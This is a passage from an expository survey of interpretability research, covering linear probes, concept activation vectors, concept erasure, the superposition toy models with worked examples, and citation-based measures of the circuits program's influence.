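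Researchers who applied probes to language met the same difficulties. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones in poorly designed experiments. They cite a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang on the lack of baselines, which proposed the control task. In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label, such as a randomly chosen part of speech, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. If a probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and 90% on the arbitrary ones, most of its success could come from memorisation. If it scored 60% on the arbitrary labels, the real result would be much more informative.

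Probes are still widely used. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, describes placing a probe after each layer of a language model as typical practice. But even with a control task, a probe does not show whether the network uses the information.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed one way to connect a direction to a network's output. For a concept such as "striped", a user collects example images and a set of random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations at a chosen layer, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector $v$. So far this is a probe. The group then asked how the network's score for a class, say "zebra", would change after a tiny step along $v$:

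$$S = \nabla h_{\text{zebra}} \cdot v ,$$

where $\nabla h_{\text{zebra}}$ is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation. The final measure is the share of zebra images for which $S$ is positive.

Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). For an image with gradient (2, −1), $S$ is 0.4, so moving toward "striped" raises the zebra score. For an image with gradient (1, −1), $S$ is −0.2. With these two images, the measure would be 50%. The measure uses only the sign of $S$, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image gets the same score as one with a large effect.

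Even two random sets of images produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images. They kept a concept only if its scores consistently differed from 50%. This ruled out a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras at one layer.

To test the concept scores against a known answer, they trained classifiers on images with captions written into them, some of which were wrong. Accuracy on images without captions then showed whether a network had relied on the picture or the text, and the scores closely tracked this. They also showed saliency maps of the same networks to 50 people. Participants correctly identified whether the picture or the text mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

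The derivative is stronger evidence than an accurate probe because it measures how the network responds to a direction, though only for very small changes. Any bias in the examples also affects it, so the derivative along a "smiling" vector built from White's unbalanced photographs would partly measure the network's sensitivity to gender.

### Concept erasure by projection

Another approach to causation is to remove a concept and see what changes. Ravfogel and others developed a widely used method for the first step in *Null It Out* (2020), which calls it iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier $w$ to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender, and deletes the part of every vector along $w$:

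$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process, because a single projection often leaves enough information for another classifier to do better than chance.

The earlier example of true and false statements shows why. The averages differed by (2, 1), and the best probe, (2, 1/9), was about 84% accurate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves only the line perpendicular to it. The two averages still differ along that line, so a new classifier can be about 56% accurate. A second projection would remove this difference too, but in two dimensions it would also remove everything else. Deleting the difference in means, (2, 1), makes the averages equal in one step, and no linear classifier can then do better than chance in this example.

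*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word vectors. A single projection along the difference in means protected against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 projections that Ravfogel and others had reported for gender. It also changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, but repeated projection did better on one measure of biased word associations.

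Both kinds of projection target linear information, so a nonlinear classifier might still recover the attribute. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using the gradients of small neural networks instead of a linear classifier. It also points out that repeated projection shrinks the representation, eventually to zero.

Researchers can use erasure as a causal test by deleting a property from a model's activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. If a probe can read the part of speech but deleting it doesn't change the predictions, the model probably wasn't using that information for the task. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Giulianelli and others (2018) and Elazar and others (2021) for similar attempts to validate probes, and observe that later calls to validate sparse autoencoders by intervention echo this earlier work.

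### Overlaps with the circuits program

Except for the later studies of erasure and of probes in language models, all of this work predates the circuits program and can't have depended on it. But some of the people involved already knew each other. Kim and colleagues thanked Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert for code that produces images from a direction, which they used to check whether a vector for "corgi" produced corgi-like pictures. Their measurements also confirmed what Olah and Mordvintsev had shown with pictures in a 2015 post on Google's research blog, that a classifier associates dumbbells with the arms holding them. One of the two networks they tested was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which the circuits program later analyzed. Martin Wattenberg, the second author, later wrote the Othello paper with Nanda and Lee.

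Ilya Sutskever is a looser link. He co-wrote the 2013 paper on random directions and a follow-up to the word-vector paper, and later co-founded OpenAI, where the circuits program began.

The other groups were further from the program's founders. White worked at a school of design in Wellington, Alain and Bengio were in Montreal, and Bolukbasi and colleagues were at Boston University and a Microsoft laboratory. Their papers cite the word-vector results or the wider literature on neural networks. Concept activation vectors are therefore independent of the circuits program but not of the people who founded it. Smile vectors and the gender direction are more plausibly independent of both.

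### A shared space and a reason for mixed neurons

None of these methods described how a direction at one layer relates to a direction at another. Word vectors came from a lookup table and smile vectors from the input to a generator. Alain and Bengio fitted each probe separately, and in ResNet-50 the activations change shape through the network. The vocabulary readings of 2020 made partial use of the space that a transformer's layers share, and Elhage and colleagues later gave a general account of that space.

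The older work also lacked a good explanation of why single neurons are misleading. Szegedy and colleagues had an explanation for word vectors, based on the same rotation argument that Elhage and colleagues later applied to the residual stream. But the argument doesn't extend to the neurons of a layer, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own value. If that function replaces negative values with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise, it becomes (1, 1), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, so one might expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

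Many neurons did not represent a single feature. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) used optimisation to produce images that excite neurons in an image classifier, and for one neuron it repeatedly produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The paper concludes that such cases reveal "how little we know about the precise function of hidden neurons". Researchers did know that networks could spread a feature over several neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites studies from 2013 onward that recovered single features by finding the right combinations of neurons. Finding these combinations undoes the mixing but doesn't explain why training would put dogs and bathtubs on the same neuron.

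## Superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs and bathtubs. These neurons are a serious obstacle to reverse-engineering a network because the weights between them have no clear meaning. The 2020 circuits essay proposed superposition as the explanation, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

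The essay couldn't test this properly because nobody has a full list of the features in a real image classifier. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could check whether training produced superposition, and under what conditions.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. But if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. A network could use the extra directions to represent more features, but those features would interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for "French" and "baseball" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. A text with a "French" strength of 5 then gives a "baseball" reading of 0.5, even if it never mentions baseball.

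A network can filter out a weak false reading like this with a nonlinear function. Filtering becomes harder when many features are active at once, because their interference adds up. This is rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many features of language are plausibly sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

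### The toy model

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which gives the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b) .$$

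Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants called the bias. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\, (x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much a real network would gain from representing feature $i$.

For comparison, the group trained the same network without the ReLU. The loss of this linear version behaves like

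$$\sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, (W_j \cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, overlap always increases the loss by more than representing an extra feature reduces it. The network therefore represents the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, regardless of how sparse the features are.

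The ReLU changes the outcome because it sets negative outputs to zero, which removes negative interference between features. With two features, one hidden dimension, $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias, the hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$. The input (0.6, 0) gives a hidden number of 0.6, and the output is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6), \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.6)) = (0.6, 0)$, the same as the input. Without the ReLU, the output would be (0.6, −0.6). The input (0, 0.6) also comes back unchanged. Reconstruction fails only when both features are active. For example, (0.6, 0.6) gives a hidden number of 0, so both outputs are 0.

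It is easy to work out when sharing the dimension pays off. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active, and let the features have importance 1 and $I$, with $I$ no greater than 1. A network that keeps only the first feature has an average loss of $Ip/3$, because the average of $x_2^2$ is 1/3 when the second feature is active. If the features share the dimension, the loss is $(1 + I)\,p^2/6$. They are both active with probability $p^2$, and each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. Sharing is better when

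$$p < \frac{2I}{1 + I} .$$

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this means each feature must be active less than about 18% of the time. At that threshold, the better weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues found a similar jump, which they call a phase change, in networks they trained.

This comparison doesn't cover every possible choice of weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without the bias. When both features are common and important, the best weights are about (0.71, 0.71), so the network stores their sum and can't distinguish them. He also found that one of the transitions is gradual.

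### The pentagon

With five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions, the arrangement the model learns depends on how sparse the features are. The last column of this table is calculated from the sparsity alone.

| Sparsity | What the network stores | Share of non-zero inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles | 100% |
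| 80% | The four most important features, in two opposite pairs | 39% |
| 90% | All five features, in a pentagon | 20% |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If they have length 1, the dot product of two neighbours is 0.309, and that of two directions that aren't neighbours is −0.809. When feature 1 is active with strength 1, the product $W^\top W x$ is therefore

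$$(1,\ 0.309,\ -0.809,\ -0.809,\ 0.309) .$$

The ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves false readings of 0.309 for features 2 and 5. Multiplying $W^\top W$ by 1.447 and setting every bias to −0.447 removes these as well:

$$1.447 \times 1 - 0.447 = 1, \qquad 1.447 \times 0.309 - 0.447 = 0 .$$

The output is then exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). By symmetry, the same holds for each of the other features.

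Multiplying $W^\top W$ by 1.447 is equivalent to lengthening each direction to about 1.20. The trained networks did something similar, with slightly negative biases and directions that extended outside the unit circle. But these particular values are exact only for a feature at full strength. A strength of 0.5 is reconstructed as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 as zero. The toy model's features can take any strength between 0 and 1, so training has to find a compromise.

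Two active features cause larger errors:

| Features active at strength 1 | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 2 are both present, they reinforce each other, so both readings are too high. Features 1 and 3 point mostly in opposite directions. When both are present, each reading starts at 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, becomes 0.276 after scaling, and falls below zero once the bias is added. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its reading is 0.447 after scaling and adding the bias. The network therefore misses both features that are present and gives a positive reading for one that is absent.

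Among inputs that contain any feature, a fifth contain at least two at 90% sparsity, but only about 2% do at 99%. The pentagon handles two features equally badly in either case, but at 99% sparsity the errors are rare enough to matter much less.

### Larger arrangements

The group then trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, giving every feature the same importance and sparsity. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

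$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2} ,$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. In a pentagon, every feature has 2/5, so the five add up to the two dimensions they occupy.

The measured values clustered at such fractions. Besides pairs and pentagons, the features formed triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and an eight-cornered shape called the square antiprism (3/8). Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another spread out over a sphere. The features behave similarly because the loss penalises overlap between them.

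The shapes distort when the features are less uniform. When one feature in a pentagon became rarer, the others moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement dropped it and placed the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side otherwise. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

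The toy model may be a limited guide to real networks, because their features are unlikely to be equally common or independent. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry they found seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their set-up. Even in the toy model, training often settled on an arrangement that wasn't the best one, so they had to train some networks many times and keep the best result.

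### From shared directions to shared neurons

None of this yet explains polysemantic neurons, because the hidden coordinates, like those of the residual stream, have no special meaning. To get neurons, the group had to apply a nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate.

They gave this version the task of computing the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each feature takes two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so a network that gave each feature its own neurons could handle only 20 features.

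With dense features, every neuron represented a single feature. When each feature was active 3% of the time, a few neurons represented many unimportant features, while the rest still represented one each. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The same layer could contain both kinds of neuron, as layers in real networks do. Many of the neurons also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. A researcher who examined only the strongest activations of such a neuron would think it represented a single feature.

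One mechanism in these networks shows how neurons can share a computation. A neuron might read feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and pass its value on to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2:

- If feature 1 equals 1, the neuron's value is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives a false 4.
- If feature 2 equals −1, the neuron's value is 0.5. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives a false 0.25.

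The interference is therefore small in one direction and large in the other. A second neuron counters the large interference by strongly suppressing output 2 whenever feature 1 is positive, and the final ReLU sets the resulting negative number to zero.

### Precursors

Elhage and colleagues said that superposition wasn't a new idea. The oldest related idea is distributed representation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Smolensky and others developed in the 1980s. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units represents a thing, and each unit is part of many patterns, so single units may be hard to interpret.

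"Distributed" can mean two things, as Elhage and colleagues show with an example from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe. Suppose a network must represent four shapes in four colours, or 16 items. It could use four neurons for shape and four for colour, which splits each item into independent features without superposition. Or it could give each item its own on-off pattern over four neurons, since $2^4 = 16$. This second code represents more items than it has neurons, but it works only if one item appears at a time, because two overlaid patterns may look like a third. Their 2022 paper puts much more emphasis than the older literature on how often features occur together.

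The mathematics of sparse coding is closer to that of superposition. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of components that could reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph by adding together only a few of them. The components they found resembled the edges and bars that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Sparse coding allows more components than dimensions, and its equation has the same form as the one for the toy model's hidden layer, a sum of directions weighted by strengths that are mostly zero. But neuroscientists usually treat the neurons as the sparse code for the input, whereas in superposition the features are sparse and the neurons hold a compressed mixture of them.

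Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics from the 2000s, is the study of when a long, mostly zero list can be recovered from few measurements. If at most $k$ of $n$ entries are non-zero, recovery takes on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ measurements. Elhage and colleagues used results of this kind to put an upper bound on how much superposition their toy model could have. If each feature has a fixed chance $p$ of being active, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Reducing $p$ from 10% to 1% raises the bound on features per dimension about fivefold.

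Compressed sensing algorithms are much more powerful than the toy model because they can search for the best solution, while the toy model has only a single matrix and a ReLU. But they normally have to recover the whole list, whereas the toy model can learn its own matrix and ignore unimportant features.

The nearest precursor concerned words with several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the vector for a word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as clothing and a drawn match. They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition". To recover them, they wrote each word vector as

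$$v_w \approx \sum_i \alpha_{w,i}\, a_i ,$$

where the $a_i$ are about 2,000 "discourse atoms" that all words share, and only a few weights $\alpha_{w,i}$ are non-zero for each word. There were more atoms than dimensions. According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), Arora and colleagues used five atoms per word and reported that the result captured the senses of English words about as well as a competent non-native speaker, and significantly better than methods based on clustering.

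Arora and colleagues had already combined sums of feature directions, more features than dimensions, and a method for finding the features. They did not apply these ideas to neurons or to the activations of a deep network. They based their explanation on a statistical model of how topics drift through a text, rather than on a limit to what a layer can hold.

The September 2022 version of *Toy Models of Superposition* didn't discuss the work of Arora and colleagues when it traced the origins of superposition. It credited the 2020 circuits essay with the hypothesis about features, and mentioned a 2019 paper that had stored several whole models in one set of weights. In a later edition, Elhage and colleagues named Arora's work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they knew of, and thanked two people for pointing out related work the paper had missed. The circuits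 program therefore seems to have reached the idea by studying polysemantic neurons, several years after Arora and colleagues had published it for words.

### What was new in 2022

Arora and colleagues inferred their atoms from word vectors whose true composition nobody knew. Elhage and colleagues knew the features in their toy model, so they could show that the network actually used superposition, not just that superposition was a convenient way to describe it. They believed this was the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network.

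"Toy Models of Superposition" also explains when superposition should happen. The older mathematics gives the conditions for recovering a sparse list from a compressed one. The toy model adds the conditions under which ordinary training will compress the list, which depend on the sparsity and importance of the features. Applied to layers with neurons, the same theory accounts for both clean and polysemantic neurons.

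The experiments were easy to repeat. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of them from an early draft, and others did so after publication. The Redwood researchers found that the boundaries between the phases looked quite different with other activation functions, so the conditions for superposition depend partly on the network's design.

The paper gave researchers a reason to distrust simple methods and to look for new ones. For example, someone worried about manipulation might use cosine similarity to compare a model's activations with those from known examples of deception. Elhage and colleagues warned that unrelated features can have positive dot products under superposition, so a high similarity might mean little. They suggested several remedies, including using sparse coding to search for the feature directions in an ordinary trained model. Lee Sharkey,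 Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tried this with sparse autoencoders and said the paper had inspired them.

### Scaling laws

Researchers with no particular interest in interpreting a network's features have since studied superposition too. Some have applied it to scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls along a power-law curve as the model grows.

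Superposition might produce such a curve because features interfere less in a wider network. If the directions of two features are random, the square of their dot product averages $1/m$ in a space with $m$ dimensions, so doubling the width of the network halves this measure of interference. If interference accounts for most of the loss, the loss falls in proportion to $1/m$, which is a power law.

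Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, showed that superposition can make the loss fall rapidly as a power of model size across many different structures of the data. They say only that this "may help explain" the scaling laws of language models. Competing explanations include a 2023 proposal by Michaud and others that networks acquire knowledge in discrete chunks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites follow-up papers on scaling by Liu and Gore, and one from April 2026 that uses superposition theory to derive a minimum width for knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

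### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a large error. In a network without superposition, only feature 1 affects the reading for feature 1. With superposition, the corresponding row of $W^\top W$ looks like

$$(1,\ \varepsilon,\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon,\ \dots) ,$$

so an attacker can shift the reading by making small changes to many unrelated features.

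Elhage and colleagues tested this by allowing changes of up to a tenth of the average size of an input. As superposition formed, the toy model became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the model to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

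They were reluctant to extend the claim to real networks, where adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites two papers that have since pursued the link, one by Gorton and Lewis (2025) and one by Stevinson and others (2026).

### The cost of computing in superposition

Storing many features in a small space is of little use if the network has to unpack them before computing with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons it takes to compute with $m$ features that are each either 0 or 1. Their main task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 only when both features are 1.

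The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features is to use one neuron per pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is the AND of $x_1$ and $x_2$. For a million features, this takes about 500 billion neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it activates when at least two members of its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair approximates their AND. If only one of the two is active, a third feature can still activate some of these neurons, but when few features are active at once, such neurons are rare and the average stays close to zero.

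This takes on the order of $m^{2/3}$ neurons, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. For a million features, that is 10,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors that could be large in practice. The group also proved that deep networks of width $d$ can imitate sparse circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$. All these results are asymptotic and apply only to on-off features.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all the pairwise ANDs in a linearly readable form. This is another reason for caution about probes, because a linear probe for "French and formal" might be accurate even in a layer that has learned nothing about that combination.

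Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise describes representing features in superposition as taking far fewer resources than computing with them. The number of features a layer can store is therefore a poor guide to how many the network can use.

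How well features can be recovered also depends on the method used to read them. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map needs a width of nearly $k^2$ to recover every combination of up to $k$ active features, while a method that searches for a sparse solution can do so with a width of roughly $k$ times a logarithmic factor. Even in the example of two opposite features in one dimension, the best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variation, however sparse the features are. With a ReLU, the share approaches 100% as the features become sparser.

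### Doubts about real networks

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, even though they led to the hypothesis, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without reference to neurons. Their definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

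Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, rather than because the network is short of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and others, who found that noise in the neurons, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can have this effect. In a follow-up to the 2022 paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer trained toy models whose neurons were all monosemantic, and suggested that, at least in some limits, this may not reduce performance. If polysemantic neurons in real networks are partly accidental, counting them will overstate how much superposition there is.

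The 2022 paper offers modest direct evidence from real networks. Elhage and colleagues observed that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer, and that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Both observations fit the toy model, but the group already knew of them from earlier work with real models when it built the toy model.

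The linear representation hypothesis has passed a harder test, because it appears to have predicted a result in advance. In a comment on the later edition, Nanda says that Olah had suggested a linear code for the Othello board before Nanda found one. The published Othello paper had left that order unclear. The evidence in the 2022 paper includes no equally clear predictive success for superposition.

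More fundamentally, nobody knows the true features of a large language model. Researchers can compare $W$ with a known list of features in the toy model, but in a real model they have to estimate the features from activations, usually with sparse autoencoders, and judge the estimates indirectly. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't establish that the model stored the autoencoder's features in superposition.

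The toy model also treats every feature as a single number, which leaves out the circles and spirals found in real models, and its theory works best for independent features. These limits are a reason to doubt that real models arrange features in pentagons, and perhaps that their transitions are as sharp. They are less of a reason to doubt the central claim that sparse features can share dimensions, which requires only that features rarely occur together and that the network can filter out weak readings. Real networks have nonlinear functions that can do this filtering, and many of the things people write about come up rarely.

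Superposition also complicates the circuits program's original plan of reading a network from its weights. If the directions of two features overlap, the weight between one of them and a later feature may be non-zero only because of the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly of Anthropic call these interference weights in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). They write that such weights have become a central issue for anyone who wants to understand a model's circuits in general. The group studied attribution graphs, which trace the computation on one example at a time, mainly to avoid these weights.

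## Tracing influence through vocabulary and citations

In most cases, one has to infer an idea's influence from what later papers cite, which words they use and how their methods work. Few researchers are as explicit as those at Conjecture who tried sparse autoencoders and said that *Toy Models of Superposition* had inspired them.

### Four kinds of evidence

Citation counts are the easiest evidence to collect. A database such as Semantic Scholar gathers papers' reference lists and matches each entry to the cited work. A citation shows only that someone had a reason to mention a work, and the total depends on what the database tracks. Elhage and colleagues published their 2021 framework on the program's own website. They also posted the 2022 superposition paper to a preprint server, where databases can find it more easily. Comparing the two totals could therefore make superposition look more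 influential than the residual stream even if researchers used both equally.

The sentence around a citation gives a better idea of why it is there. One paper might cite the 2021 framework in a list of earlier work on transformers, while another might cite it as the reason for intervening at a particular point in the network. Software can sort citing sentences into rough types, such as background and methods.

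Counting how often papers use a term can reveal influence that citations miss. A researcher searches the full text of papers for the term and divides the number of matches in each year by the number of papers published that year. "Residual stream" suits this method because it is distinctive and the vectors it describes previously had other names, such as "hidden states". Counts of "feature" and "direction" are less useful because machine learning researchers used both words long before 2020, and "superposition" also has a meaning in physics. Even when a term is distinctive, people can adopt it without adopting the idea, so the count measures only the spread of the term.

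Reading the methods section is slow, but it is the only way to find out whether a paper's method depends on an idea. The reader asks which steps of the procedure would change without the idea.

### Four grades of dependence

This table grades how much a paper depends on one idea. The grade comes from the first rule that fits, reading from the top. The idea in all the examples is the residual stream as a shared channel.

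| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential step | Some step of the procedure would fail or make no sense without the idea | Merullo and colleagues' search for heads that write to and read from the same few dimensions |
| Working hypothesis | The researchers give the idea as a reason for a choice, but the procedure would run without it | Dar and colleagues' appeal to the stream to justify reading attention outputs as words |
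| Notation | Replacing the idea's terms with older ones changes only the wording | Belrose and colleagues' use of "residual stream" in describing the tuned lens |
| None visible | The paper uses neither the idea nor its terms | Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors |

The grade applies to the idea, not to where the researchers got it. Word-vector arithmetic depends on directions, but it couldn't have taken them from the circuits program, which began seven years later. A grader therefore needs to record the likely source separately, using citations, acknowledgements, shared authors and dates. The two records need to stay separate in the next section, which grades individual steering papers.

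The hardest distinction to make is between using an idea as notation and using it as a working hypothesis, because researchers often write the motivation for a method after they know it worked. The Othello paper by Nanda and colleagues left unclear whether the prediction came before the result, and only a later comment from Nanda indicated that it did. An early draft or a record of failed attempts would be better evidence than a polished introduction.

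Two people should also grade each paper separately, though a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If each labeled a random 90% of papers "notation" and the rest "working hypothesis", they would still agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

### How interpretability influenced language research

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured the influence of interpretability and analysis research on the rest of natural language processing. They started with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology. They then added the works these papers cite and the works that cite them, producing a graph of 185,384 papers. They took the topics of the original papers from conference records and used a classifier to predict the topics of the others from their titles and abstracts. On two sets of papers with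 known labels, the classifier identified interpretability and analysis papers with 78.1% and 87.8% accuracy.

A few famous papers can skew an average, so the group compared topics by the chance that a random paper from one has more citations than a random paper from another. For 2023, an interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper. Only papers on ethics and on large language models tended to have more citations than interpretability papers that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the topic.

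The group also surveyed 138 people in the spring of 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those who didn't, 60% said the research gave them ideas, and 65% said it changed their mental model of what language models can and can't do. The second figure is especially relevant to framings, because a changed mental model may never lead to a citation.

Respondents mostly thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may know the field better, but may also be judging it by its average paper, while outsiders know only its best papers. These are opinions about what would have happened, and they concern the whole subfield, of which the circuits program is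 a small part.

Researchers mostly cited the leading interpretability papers as background, and less often for their methods. Semantic Scholar labels some citations as highly influential, and Mosbach and colleagues found 456 papers on other topics with such a citation to one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics had no highly influential citation to any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most prominent work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

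The study gives new metaphors as a possible reason that some interpretability papers are influential. Its examples include reading from and writing to the "residual stream", and Geva and colleagues' description of feed-forward layers as memories. The study can't show how these metaphors affected later methods, because the researchers judged the themes of papers from titles and abstracts.

Its starting set also leaves out the large machine learning conferences, posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Anthropic's own articles. The group acknowledges this and notes that survey respondents mentioned some of the missing posts. The citation results still probably understate the circuits program's influence, since much of the work closest to it appeared in those places.

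### Counting the name of the field

Other researchers have counted how often the label "mechanistic interpretability" appears. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, tried several searches in academic databases and described two kinds of error. "Broadness" means including papers about mechanistic explanations that have nothing to do with AI models, and "exclusion" means missing relevant papers that don't use the label.

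| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | Too broad |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" and "neural networks" | Excluded too much |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning" | Chosen as the best compromise |

The errors also depended on the database. In PubMed, which covers medicine, most results were about mechanistic explanations in that field, including a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. In Web of Science, the results were accurate but few. The label alone returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, while "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 for 2024. The compromise search adds a second term to exclude irrelevant results, but it can't recover papers that lack the first term or blog posts that the database doesn't index.

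*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides a newer count, covering 80,814 papers from five major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Its keywords come from paper titles and, where available, author-supplied keyword lists. The shares in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Year | Papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" | All papers | Share |
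|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The number of papers grew almost eightfold in two years, but their share rose a little under fivefold because the conferences also grew. For 2024, these five conferences yielded more papers than all of Web of Science did, which suggests that a database can miss many papers.

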